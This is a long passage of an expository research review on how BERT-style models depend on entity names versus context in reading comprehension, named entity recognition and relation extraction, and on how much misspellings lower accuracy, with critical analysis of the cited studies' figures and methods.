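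Missing evidence also makes the drop harder to interpret. If a passage never says which film the campaign inspired, even a careful human reader could only guess once the title has changed. Suppose a quarter of the TriviaQA passages are like this, and BERT used to get 60% of those questions right by recognising the name. Losing all of those correct answers would lower its score by about 15 points, as much as the whole drop from the original names to names from the same test set. The renamed score would then measure BERT's reading more accurately, because trivia knowledge would have inflated the original score.

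This can't account for the results with random strings. The passages contain the same evidence whether the new name is "Morton Winfrey" or a random string, yet BERT's score on TriviaQA falls another 34 points with the random string.

### Places, larger models and names from other countries

Renaming places lowered BERT's scores the most. When the new names came from a database, its score on TriviaQA fell by 36.3 points for places, 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. On HotpotQA, the drops were 11.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models had too few examples of place names to generalise from, since the TriviaQA training set has about 12,000 different ones, compared with 54,000 names of people and 40,000 of organisations.

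The renaming method probably contributes as well. It changes only the answer, so a passage about Egypt may become one about Iceland that still mentions Cairo and the Nile. Few people's names are tied to so many other words in the text.

Larger models scored higher but were no more robust. On TriviaQA, swapping in database names lowered scores by 23.7 points for the larger version of BERT and 23.0 for the smaller one. The corresponding drops were 19.7 and 18.1 points for RoBERTa, and 15.9 and 16.0 for SpanBERT.

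The American statistics cover only some of the names a deployed system would encounter, so Yan and colleagues also tested French, Indian, Arabic and Chinese names in Latin letters. BERT found 54.6% of the people in TriviaQA with American names, 56.1% with French names, 51.9% with Indian, 48.8% with Arabic and 44.8% with Chinese. The gap between American and Chinese names was 9.8 points on TriviaQA and 8.4 on SearchQA. SpanBERT's gaps were less than half as large, at 3.9 and 3.7. BERT's scores varied by two to four points between training runs, so the small differences may be noise, but all three models scored lower on Chinese names than on American ones in both datasets.

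Among American first names, neither popularity nor gender ambiguity made a noticeable difference. On TriviaQA, SpanBERT averaged 73.0 with popular names and 72.7 with unpopular ones. This agrees with what Jeoung and colleagues found about name frequency and average accuracy.

### Lost knowledge or unfamiliar names?

Renaming an entity can remove two kinds of information a model can use to find the answer. One is entity knowledge, the facts the model learned in training about the named entity, such as that Michelle Obama is married to Barack Obama. The other is name clues, statistical hints in the name itself, such as that it is probably a man's name or that it resembles the usual answers in the dataset.

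Yan and colleagues used their three sources of names to separate the effect of losing entity knowledge from the effect of unfamiliar names. With names from the same test set, the model can't use what it knows about the original entity, but the new names look just like those it was trained on. They therefore attribute the drop in performance between the original names and these names to lost entity knowledge. They attribute any further drop with database names or random strings to the model's trouble with unfamiliar names.

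| Model | TriviaQA: drop with same-test-set names | TriviaQA: further drop with database names | SearchQA: drop with same-test-set names | SearchQA: further drop with database names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.4 | 8.6 | 15.9 | 3.4 |
| RoBERTa | 10.8 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| SpanBERT | 10.8 | 5.2 | 12.9 | 2.4 |

On this reading, RoBERTa and SpanBERT depend on entity knowledge to about the same degree, but SpanBERT handles strange names better. The results with random strings support this. When names were replaced with random strings rather than other names from the same test set, RoBERTa scored 32 points lower on TriviaQA and 40 lower on SearchQA, while SpanBERT scored only 16 and 19 lower. SpanBERT can treat an unknown string as a unit, perhaps because it was trained to predict whole runs of word pieces. Yan and colleagues later tried extra pretraining with whole names hidden for the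 same reason. They also describe BERT as much more sensitive to unfamiliar names than the other two models, but on SearchQA it lost fewer points than RoBERTa in this comparison.

Comparing same-test-set names with database names is useful because the names differ in familiarity while the rest of the passage stays the same. Yan and colleagues measured unfamiliarity as the percentage of answer-name parts that never occur in any name in the training passages. For TriviaQA, this was 2% with the original or same-test-set names and 83% with database names. For SQuAD, it rose from 24% to 92%, yet BERT's score was the same with both kinds of name. This suggests that unfamiliar names don't hurt a model by themselves, but do when fine-tuning has taught it to rely on names.

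The two causes do not separate as cleanly as the table suggests, for several reasons.

- A name from the same test set brings knowledge of its own. One sentence in the TriviaQA paper places the Battle of El Alamein in Egypt. If Iceland replaces Egypt, the model loses a helpful fact and also faces a statement that conflicts with what it has learned about Iceland. The drop includes both effects.
- An obscure database name has few facts attached to it, so it causes less conflict. Part of the cost of unfamiliarity may therefore be hidden by a gain.
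- For organisations, even same-test-set names disturb the name clues. Yan and colleagues trained a tagger on SQuAD passages and tested whether it recognised the answers as names. For people and places, its accuracy hardly changed when the replacements came from the same test set, but for organisations it fell from 60.1% to 50.6%. Replacing single words in a company's name probably produces combinations that don't look like companies.
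- The database has no rare words to offer for organisations, so the program left words like "Hufflepuff" unchanged in that condition. This makes the database drop for organisations look smaller than it should.

Later work suggests that models struggle when real and invented details conflict. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, replaced names, numbers and dates in Wikipedia passages with invented ones and asked recent large language models questions about the passages. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced items rose towards half, then partly recovered when all were replaced, so a mixture of real and invented details was harder than a consistent fiction. Renaming only the answer also creates such a mixture. These models are very different from BERT, but the result is a reason not to attribute all of the first drop to lost knowledge.

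Mistakes in the renaming add to that drop too. Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA questions by hand for each type of entity:

| Step | People | Organisations | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the replaceable words | 93.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Replacing every mention | 86.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

If mistakes in the two steps are independent, about 19% of the renamed questions about people and about 10% of those about places contain at least one. A missed mention is the more serious kind because the old name stays in the passage, and a model that marks it gets no credit. With 30 questions per cell, the estimates are rough, and a measured 86.7% is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 95%. Still, faulty renaming is unlikely to explain the main pattern, since places had the fewest mistakes and by far the largest drop. The check did not have people answer the renamed questions,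 which would have shown how many were still answerable.

### African names in SQuAD

Yan and colleagues renamed only the answer, but Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, tried to rename everything. They noticed that about 90% of the most frequent cities and countries in SQuAD 2.0 were in Europe or the Americas. So they replaced people, organisations, nationalities, cities, countries and other locations throughout the passages, questions and answers with African ones from the database Wikidata. They used the result, AfriSQuAD2, only as a test set. The models, which included a newer relative of BERT called DeBERTa, had all been fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 in the ordinary way.

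| Model | Original exact match | With African names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 75.57 | 74.42 | 1.15 |
| BERT, larger | 80.83 | 79.29 | 1.54 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 80.35 | 78.05 | 2.30 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 85.08 | 81.60 | 3.48 |
| DeBERTa, smaller | 83.84 | 80.32 | 3.52 |
| DeBERTa, larger | 88.07 | 84.14 | 3.93 |

In Siro and Ajayi's results, the larger models scored higher with African names than the smaller ones did but lost slightly more points, which is close to what Yan and colleagues found. Siro and Ajayi nevertheless write that the larger models were less affected.

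The small drops in the average scores conceal a bigger change. On the questions in SQuAD 2.0 that have an answer, the larger BERT fell from 79.41 to 71.50. On the unanswerable ones, where the model should decline to answer, it rose from 82.25 to 87.06. The two kinds are about equally common, so the loss of 7.9 points and the gain of 4.8 nearly cancel out. A simple explanation is that unfamiliar names made BERT decline to answer more often, which would lower its score on answerable questions and raise it on unanswerable ones. It had probably not become better at recognising unanswerable questions. In a sample that Siro and Ajayi checked by hand, BERT had wrongly declined 40% of the answerable questions.

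Renaming may have made some of these passages harder. A passage on the Normans, who gave their name to Normandy, now describes "the Aremu" who gave their name to Nairobi, and the two names no longer resemble each other. In a check of 50 passages, Siro and Ajayi found that the replacements were accurate for 88.9% of people's names, 94.6% of city names and 96.4% of country names.

To find which type of name caused the most trouble, Siro and Ajayi also left one type at a time unchanged. Keeping the original organisations brought the larger BERT back to 80.61, nearly its original score, and keeping the original people brought it to 80.08. Keeping the original cities lowered the score to 78.54, probably by chance or because the real cities clashed with the new countries. Places were therefore not the main difficulty here, although they were for Yan and colleagues. But the two experiments used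 different datasets and names and changed different amounts of the passage, and Siro and Ajayi report only one random renaming.

### When the passage contradicts a learned fact

Longpre and colleagues edited passages in much the same way as Yan and colleagues, but they wanted to know whether a model follows the passage or what it has learned when the two disagree. In one example, they asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War and gave it a passage in which the country declared war on Taiwan. The model still answered "Germany".

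They considered only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change, and sorted its new answers into three groups: the original answer, the substitute now in the passage, and anything else. If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes, the memorisation ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

For T5 trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions with unseen answers. Most of this memorisation therefore came from fine-tuning on particular answers, not from general knowledge learned in pretraining. On the training questions and on new questions with familiar answers, the ratio also increased with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory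 vs. Context?*, found a similar tendency across 31 newer models, though it varied a good deal between model families. They also found that rewording a question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points.

Once "Taiwan" has replaced "Germany" everywhere in the passage, a BERT-style extractive model has no "Germany" left to mark, so it can't make T5's mistake in the same way. Longpre and colleagues tested RoBERTa and found a memorisation ratio close to zero. But it marked something other than the substitute at least 15% of the time, and 27% of the time on news articles, a kind of text it had not been trained on. In a sample of 40 such answers, 65% were unrelated parts of the passage and 25% were incomplete versions of the new name, like "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

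That 15% seems much worse than the two or three points that BERT lost on Natural Questions when the replacement names came from the same test set, although the edits are nearly identical. Part of the difference comes from how the results were measured. Longpre and colleagues counted every correct answer that became wrong, while Yan and colleagues reported only the net change in the score. Longpre and colleagues also replaced dates and numbers, which can produce nonsense such as "1000 sq metres farmers". People chose the expected answer 82% of the time on the altered questions, compared with 91% on the originals, so flaws in the altered questions account for some of the model's failures.

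Low memorisation is therefore weak evidence that an extractive model follows the passage, since the format prevents it from giving the old answer. Models that write freely can give that answer, so they are a better test of whether renaming makes a model answer from memory. Tighidet and colleagues included questions whose answers the passage states outright. When they replaced the real entities with invented ones, accuracy on these questions fell for all nine large language models tested, by 1.9 to 9.3 points, and the drop was statistically significant for six. But the old, real-world answer accounted for at most 1% of each model's mistakes on these questions.

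## Does a model judge an entity by its name or by its context?

In reading comprehension, the model has to find a name. In other tasks, it has to determine something about the entity itself, such as its type or its relation to another entity. The simplest of these is named entity recognition, in which the model finds the names in a text and labels each with its type.

*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". A reader can tell that Nicholas Romanov is a person from the name, since Nicholas is a common first name and many Slavic surnames end in "-ov", or from the verb, since only people abdicate. In ordinary text, the name and the context usually point to the same label, so a high score doesn't show which one a model relies on. To find out,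 researchers hid the name or the rest of the sentence, replaced the name, or collected sentences in which the name and context point to different labels.

### Hiding the name or the sentence

Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT on the CoNLL-2003 news articles and limited its input to either the word alone or the context alone. The word-only version was trained on single words without their sentences. The context-only version was the ordinary fine-tuned model, but at test time they replaced one word at a time with a meaningless marker and had the model label the hidden word. They repeated the test on Wikipedia text without retraining, and on MUC-6, an older news collection, after retraining. The table gives F1 scores.

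| Test text | Full BERT | Word only | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 51.6 |
| Wikipedia | 75.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| MUC-6 | 96.7 | 76.5 | 73.5 |

They concluded that recognising the names is the main reason for the high scores. The first row supports this, but the comparison puts context at a disadvantage. The word-only model was trained without context, while the context-only model had never seen the marker that hides words before the test. The context-only model also had to classify hidden verbs and prepositions, and its precision on CoNLL-2003 was only 43.1%.

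The gap almost disappears on MUC-6. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the large gap on CoNLL-2003 to the many names its test set shares with its training set. But by their own count, the overlap is about the same in both datasets (64.6% and 64.1% of the words in names). A more likely reason is that the MUC-6 sentences contain more clues to a name's type. A title such as "Mr." precedes 35% of the people's names in its test set, compared with less than 3% in CoNLL-2003.

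They also gave the context-only task to people. They took 200 words from CoNLL-2003 that an older context-only network, an LSTM, had mislabelled, and showed three annotators each sentence with the word missing. The majority chose the right label for 23.5% of the words and a wrong one for 55.5%, and there was no majority for the rest. In a sentence about the granddaughter of "____'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", the annotators expected a person, but the missing word was "Italy".

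Because the sample contains only the network's errors, we can't use it to estimate how often people could manage without the name in general. But in many of the sentences, the context doesn't settle the entity's type, so a model has to use the name, as a person would. Context-only BERT correctly labelled 66% of the words that people got right and 49% of those they didn't. Some of its correct labels in the second group may come from patterns in the dataset. For instance, about a third of the organisations in the test set appear in sports scores of the form "France 0 Italy 1".

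BERT also seems to make poor use of some of its evidence. If someone could pick whichever of the three versions was right for each word, F1 would rise from 92.5 to 96.5 on CoNLL-2003 and from 75.2 to 90.1 on Wikipedia. These scores are upper limits, because picking requires the answer key, and with only a few possible labels, one of three attempts will sometimes be right by luck. Still, the 15-point gain on Wikipedia is large, and it means that the full model often gets a word wrong when the name or the context alone would have led to the right label.

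### Names from other countries

In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) changed people's names and kept the sentences whole, which avoids the unnatural inputs that hiding a word produces. They replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with the same one, such as John Smith, and scored the models. They repeated this with 20 names from each of the 15 most populous countries and averaged the results, so the test measures average-case performance. For the United States, they also used a second list of "difficult" names, which included Native American and African American names and names that are also places (Madison) or ordinary words (Brown).

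| People's names | BERT's precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Philippines | 98.6 | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| Ethiopia | 98.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Nigeria | 98.2 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| United States, difficult | 98.1 | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| Vietnam | 98.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Precision hardly changed, but BERT missed 16% of the words in the Vietnamese names, compared with about 2% in the original names. The average loss of 8 points is far more than the tenth of a point that the Bombay group's coreference model lost when given random names.

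A few names may account for much of it. Agarwal and colleagues list the worst names only for an older LSTM. Its average F1 on Vietnamese names was 84.2, but it scored 37.9 on "My On" and 62.5 on "Thien Thai". The other 18 Vietnamese names averaged 88. The lowest score of all, 37.8, was on "Trinity Washington", an American name made of two words that are mostly used for other things in English.

A second version also replaced places and organisations. BERT's F1 over all entity types was 94.4 on the original text, 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. Some of the altered sentences are implausible, which weakens the context as evidence. In one, Long An, a Vietnamese province, defends the Asian Cup title that Japan held in the original.

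In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) reported much larger losses. They looked up each entity of the OntoNotes test set in Wikidata and replaced it with another of the same class, such as "big city", so Beijing might become Bari. For people, they combined first, middle and last names at random. BERT's score fell from 90.6 to 59.2 and RoBERTa's from 92.4 to 63.4.

These replacements were not a random sample. Lin and colleagues kept a name only if the tested models mislabelled it when it stood alone as a whole sentence. That makes the scores a poor guide to how models cope with new names in general, but they are good evidence on a different point. A model that looked only at the name would get nearly all such names wrong, so BERT must have used the surrounding words to correct a large share of the labels. (It is unclear whether the filter covered people's names, but those are only 27%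 of the entities.)

Lin and colleagues conclude instead that the models memorise names and make little use of context. They rely on a second test, in which they kept the names and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. BERT's F1 then fell only to 85.8. But the name test was harsher, because the researchers chose names that the tested models themselves mislabelled. For the context test, they took words that BERT predicted would fit the sentence and chose those that caused errors in a weaker LSTM.

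Some swaps also removed information that any reader would use. "Beijing Traffic Radio Station" became "Beijing Tiyu Guangbo", and RoBERTa labelled the station a person. The original name includes the words "Radio Station", but a reader would need to know some Chinese to tell what the new name refers to.

### Obama, a city in Japan

The cleanest of the recognition tests replaces nothing. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, searched Wikipedia for real sentences in which the context contradicts the usual meaning of a name. For example, "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture" is about a Japanese city. They built the collection, called NRB, as follows:

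1. They took names that Wikipedia lists as having several bearers, and found the type of each bearer in a database.
2. They ran an existing tagger from Stanford on sentences from the bearers' articles, and kept those where it gave the name a wrong type with a confidence above 0.85.
3. They ran a second tagger that sees only the few words around an empty slot. For the Obama sentence, its probabilities were 0.61 for a place, 0.28 for an organisation and 0.11 for a person. They kept the sentence if this tagger was right by a clear margin.
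4. A person removed the sentences with a wrong label or too little context, which were only 1.3% of the total.

This left 5,275 sentences. A control set of about the same size uses the same names in their expected sense, such as Obama the president, in sentences where the context provides little information. The table shows F1 for models trained on CoNLL-2003. The two fine-tuned models are versions of SpanBERT.

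| Model | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with Flair vectors | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| LSTM with ELMo vectors | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| LSTM with BERT vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, smaller | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, larger | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

All five models score within about a point of each other on the ordinary test, but their scores on NRB span 48 points. Using context therefore hardly improves a model's score on the ordinary test. Nearly all the errors are in the entity's type, since the models found the name's boundaries more than 99% of the time.

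Fine-tuned BERT thus followed the context in about three quarters of these sentences and failed in the rest, although a few neighbouring words are enough to determine the entity's type. The Stanford tagger's mistakes determined which sentences were included, so the result doesn't estimate how often BERT misreads ambiguous names in everyday text. It isn't a worst case for BERT either, since nobody chose the sentences to make it fail. Ghaddar and colleagues also machine-translated both sets into seven other languages. The BERT models for those languages scored between 54 and 72 on NRB and between 86 and 96 on the control sentences.

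The researchers tested why fine-tuned models did so much better than the LSTMs. Larger LSTMs did worse, while a BERT cut down to four layers still reached 52. When they fine-tuned BERT from random starting values, keeping only its pretrained vectors for word pieces, its score dropped to the level of the LSTMs. They attribute the gap to BERT's pretraining, in which it learned to predict hidden words. This is plausible but incomplete, since the LSTM with BERT vectors also drew on that pretraining and scored only 38.3. Pretraining seems to help mainly when fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained network itself, rather than training a new one on top of it.

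The larger BERT scored much lower, 25.5, on a cruder test in which Ghaddar and colleagues shuffled the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set regardless of type, so a place name might replace a person's. They warn against reading too much into such tests. In "James won the league", the name is the only clue to whether the winner is a person or a team. If a city's name replaces "James", it is not an error for the model to stop labelling the winner a person.

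### Who is related to whom

A relation extraction system takes a sentence with two marked entities and outputs the relation between them, such as "founded by" for SpaceX and Elon Musk, or outputs that the sentence states none. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) found that in some cases models did better when given only the two names than when given the sentence with the names removed.

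Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, examined this more closely on TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 examples. They gave BERT the input in five forms:

| Input | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 68.3 |
| Sentence with each name replaced by its type | 68.6 |
| Sentence with neutral markers in place of names | 57.0 |
| The two names, no sentence | 46.6 |
| The two types, no sentence | 27.7 |

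In the first two rows, BERT did just as well with the labels "person" and "organisation" as with the actual names, so the names contributed little beyond type. Removing the type as well lowered the score by 11 points. But names do carry some information beyond type. In the last two rows, where the model saw no sentence, names scored 19 points higher than types.

Peng and colleagues give examples in which BERT's answer matches a name's label in the training data but contradicts the sentence. One sentence states that a woman "was born in Washington state", but BERT answered that she lived there. In the training data, Washington appears only as a state of residence. Another sentence reports that Bank of America Corp. acquired Countrywide Financial, but BERT found no relation, which is the only label Bank of America has in the training data. Hiding the names also causes errors, because replacing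 both "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" with "person" removes the evidence that they are the same boy.

They also sampled cases that BERT got right with the names but wrong with neutral markers in their place. In 42% of these, the sentence states the relation clearly, so BERT had probably relied on the names rather than the wording. In 31%, a person couldn't have identified the relation without the names either. In the other 27%, replacing the names made the sentence ambiguous, for instance about whether it referred to a city or a country.

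If a model relies on an entity's name instead of the rest of the sentence, swapping names should break its predictions. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, swapped names in the TACRED test set, which has only 420 different names as the first entity in its 15,509 examples. They drew the new people and organisations in the resulting benchmark, ENTRED, from a Wikipedia list of more than 900,000 names. F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0 for LUKE, a relative of RoBERTa with added vectors for entities, and from 74.6 to 49.3 for IRE, another strong system.

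The procedure is close to a worst-case search, though the abstract describes it only as random replacement. After each round of swaps, Wang and colleagues swapped names again in the examples the model still got right, for up to 200 rounds. As with the fifty-name searches, the drops of 38% and 34% don't require a high failure rate per swap. If each swap had a 0.2% chance of making a correct prediction wrong, 200 rounds would be enough to flip a third of them.

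One swap put the names "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter" into a sentence about a loan agreement, and LUKE answered that one was a member of the other. It gave the same answer when given only the two names, which suggests that it relied on them rather than the sentence. Other swaps are less fair because they remove useful evidence. One sentence originally mentioned a victim named Kercher and her mother, "Arline Kercher". The swap replaced their names with Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, so the word "mother" still states the relation, but a shared surname no longer supports it.

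When Wang and colleagues also replaced names with entity types, IRE's score on the original sentences dropped from 74.6 to 60.9. This fits poorly with the earlier result from Peng and colleagues, in which BERT lost nothing. Either stronger systems get more out of names, or the two groups hid the names in different ways. The earlier finding about types may therefore hold only for models like the one Peng and colleagues tested.

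### What a name suggests by itself

Pretrained models have associations with names before fine-tuning. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) showed this with fill-in-the-blank questions such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ____". BERT correctly predicted French for Marais, but incorrectly predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, also a French speaker.

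To measure how much such guessing helps, they first asked BERT about each part of a name separately, for example in which language "Jean" or "Marais" is a common name. They removed a question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses for either part. The smaller BERT had correctly answered 72.2% of the 977 questions about native languages, but only 45.8% of the 415 that remained. It had therefore been right on about 92% of the removed questions.

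Most of BERT's loss comes from the names. It is unlikely that the removed questions were just easier, for instance because they were about better-known people. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT whose input has a single vector for the person, derived from Wikipedia, in place of the spelled-out name. Its accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 81.9% on the same selection. BERT's remaining 45.8% accuracy may be real entity knowledge, though some of it could be lucky guesses of a common answer such as French.

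A model can also associate a first name with one famous person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave text-generating models a first name and recorded the most probable next word. Given only "Donald", the largest GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. When the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend, the probability was still 34.1%. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, while its predecessor GPT, which was trained on fiction, never produced a newsmaker's surname when given only the first name.

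Those models are not BERT-style, but Shwartz and colleagues ran a related test on RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on SQuAD. They wrote 26 short templates, each with two people and a question about them, filled in two names of the same gender, and then swapped the names so that only the roles changed. The swap changed the larger RoBERTa's prediction in 9.8% of all cases and in 34.6% of those involving "Hillary". "Emily" had the second-highest rate, 19.6%, so fame does not fully explain the effect. After fine-tuning on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, the rate was only 2.5%. The researchers suggest that Winogrande's many anonymous characters weaken the model's associations with names, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

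### Facts, clues or too few examples?

A model could misjudge an entity because it has memorised facts about someone with that name, because the name resembles names of a certain type or origin, or because the name appeared in too few contexts during training. The first two causes correspond, respectively, to entity knowledge and name clues in reading comprehension.

BERT's answer of "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi is a clear case of relying on a name clue. The answer is false, so it cannot be a memorised fact about him, and the version of BERT without access to the spelling of his name answered correctly. BERT's behaviour with "Hillary" looks more like entity knowledge, but that experiment has no comparable control.

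In relation extraction, much of what BERT associates with specific names seems to come from the fine-tuning data rather than from facts learned in pretraining. Peng and colleagues also tested a simpler network without BERT's pretraining, and it reached an F1 of 43.4 from the two names alone, close to BERT's 46.6. If BERT relied mainly on what it learned about companies and politicians in pretraining, the gap should have been wider. The errors with Washington and Bank of America also suggest that BERT learned many of these associations in fine-tuning.

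NRB is evidence against the idea that models fail simply because a name is rare, since BERT handled the same names almost perfectly in the control set. How often a name refers to a particular entity could still matter. BERT must have seen "Obama" used for the president far more often than for the city, and this test cannot distinguish memorised facts about the president from a simple tendency to treat "Obama" as a person.

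The experiment with names from different countries hardly separates the effect of a name being rare from the effect of it looking like an ordinary word. Vietnamese names are probably rare in BERT's English training text, but some also look like ordinary English words, and nobody counted how often each name occurred. The list of difficult American names has the same problem because it mixes uncommon names with very common words such as "Brown". RockNER and ENTRED complicate the comparison further because one filtered its names and the other searched for names that harm the model's performance.

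*Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) provides the most direct evidence on rare names. It examined American first names in BERT and three other models, and found that a rare name's vector varies less from sentence to sentence than a common name's does. In the strongest case, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors across contexts was −0.76. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model ties a rare name too closely to the few contexts in which it appeared during training. That would explain why context sometimes fails to correct a model's initial misreading of a rare name. But the experiment did not test whether these vectors lead to wrong answers. Rarity is also hard to separate from social associations, because names of women and of non-white people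 were less frequent in the training text.

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had large language models choose between two names to complete a sentence, and found that a name's rarity had at most a minor influence. The order of the names mattered most, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. The number of pieces in a name had no visible effect. Popularity could still have a stronger effect in entity recognition, where models label names rather than choose between them.

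## How much do misspellings cost?

Estimates of how much misspellings lower accuracy vary widely. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) put one typo into each SQuAD question, and BERT's exact match fell from 80.4 to 23.6. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) had people retype SQuAD questions without seeing their own typing, and exact match fell from 72.8 to 69.2. Most of the difference arises because *Adv-BERT* searched for typos that would hurt the model, while *NoiseQA* used typos that people made by accident.

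### One typo in the right word

Sun and colleagues also tested BERT on sentiment analysis by having it classify 872 sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They used six kinds of typo: an extra letter, a missing letter, two swapped letters, a neighbouring key ("0h" for "oh"), a similar sound ("agg" for "egg") and entries from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings.

To decide where to put a typo, they computed the gradient of the model's error for each word piece. This measures how fast the error would change if the piece's vector moved slightly, so a word with a large gradient has a strong influence on the prediction. Their algorithm then works as follows:

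1. It picks a word, which is either the one with the largest gradient, the one with the smallest, or a random one.
2. It lists typos for that word and runs BERT on the sentence with each of them.
3. If any typo makes the prediction wrong, the search stops and the sentence counts as an error.
4. If none does, the algorithm keeps the most damaging typo and starts again, up to a maximum number of typos.

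The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Maximum typos | Most influential words | Least influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 84.9 | 51.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

(Another table in the paper gives 70.3% instead of 69.0% for one typo in the most influential word, and the text's figure of a 22.6-point drop agrees with 70.3%.)

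In the last column, only the choice of word is random. The algorithm still tries typos on that word until one of them works, so this isn't an average-case test. The accuracy of 39.3% supports this reading. If ten random typos made every sentence unreadable, BERT would still be right about half the time, because there are only two possible answers. With 872 sentences, chance would move accuracy a point or two from 50%, not eleven. Accuracy can fall this far below 50% only if something selects typos that push the prediction towards the wrong answer. A single accidental typo in a random word should therefore lower accuracy by less than the 6.8 points in the table, though the paper doesn't show how much less.

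Typos in random words eventually do more harm than typos in the most influential words, because the gradient-based search for influential words keeps returning to words that already contain typos and stalls at 53.0%.

Sun and colleagues also ran the sentences with typos in influential words through two older, non-transformer classifiers. One typo lowered accuracy by about 6 points, from 85.7% to 79.8% for one classifier and from 85.4% to 79.0% for the other. This suggests that much of BERT's 23-point loss comes from tailoring the typos to BERT. The older classifiers aren't necessarily more robust to typos than BERT, since nobody searched for the typos that would hurt them most.

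On SQuAD, where the typos went into the questions, the losses were larger still:

| One typo in | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No word | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| The most influential word | 23.6 | 45.9 |
| A random word | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| The least influential word | 41.8 | 67.6 |

A typical typo in the least important word of a question probably does not lower exact match by 39 points. In one of their tests, Ravichander and colleagues put a neighbouring-key typo into each word with a probability of 25%, which is two or three typos in a ten-word question. They did not search for damaging typos, and exact match fell by 11 points. Even when they misspelled every noun and adjective, F1 fell by only 11.7 points. The other experiment did search, which is the most likely reason a single typo did so much more damage there.

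Sun and colleagues conclude that question answering is much more brittle than sentiment analysis. This may be true, but the search can also cause an error more easily in question answering, because an answer stops being an exact match as soon as it gains or loses a word, while a sentiment prediction can go wrong in only one way.

They also found that hitting a neighbouring key was the most damaging kind of typo and adding a letter was the least. Again, the search may be partly responsible. A five-letter word has only five possible deletions and four swaps of adjacent letters, but dozens of neighbouring-key slips. If the algorithm tries every possible typo, neighbouring-key slips have many more chances to change the prediction.

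### Typos at random

Kumar and colleagues put random keyboard typos, chosen without any search, into both the training and test data. Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021) used the same method in a follow-up, also called *Noisy Text Data*, that covers more tasks and models.

Three datasets appear in both papers. IMDB contains whole film reviews, and SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews. STS-B contains pairs of sentences whose similarity the model rates from 0 to 5. The scores for IMDB and SST-2 are F1, and the score for STS-B is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's. All scores are for the smaller BERT.

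| Characters replaced | IMDB, Kumar | IMDB, Bagla | SST-2, Kumar | SST-2, Bagla | STS-B, Kumar | STS-B, Bagla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.938 | 0.89 | 0.918 | 0.89 | 0.896 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.914 | 0.80 | 0.880 | 0.75 | 0.779 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.882 | 0.70 | 0.847 | 0.65 | 0.624 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.843 | 0.60 | 0.804 | 0.40 | 0.490 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.810 | 0.54 | 0.790 | 0.29 | 0.398 |

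The two papers have two authors in common, and their sentence-similarity scores at 10% noise are nearly the same. On whole reviews, however, one paper reports a score of 0.62 and the other 0.882. Neither gives its training settings, so any explanation for the difference is partly a guess.

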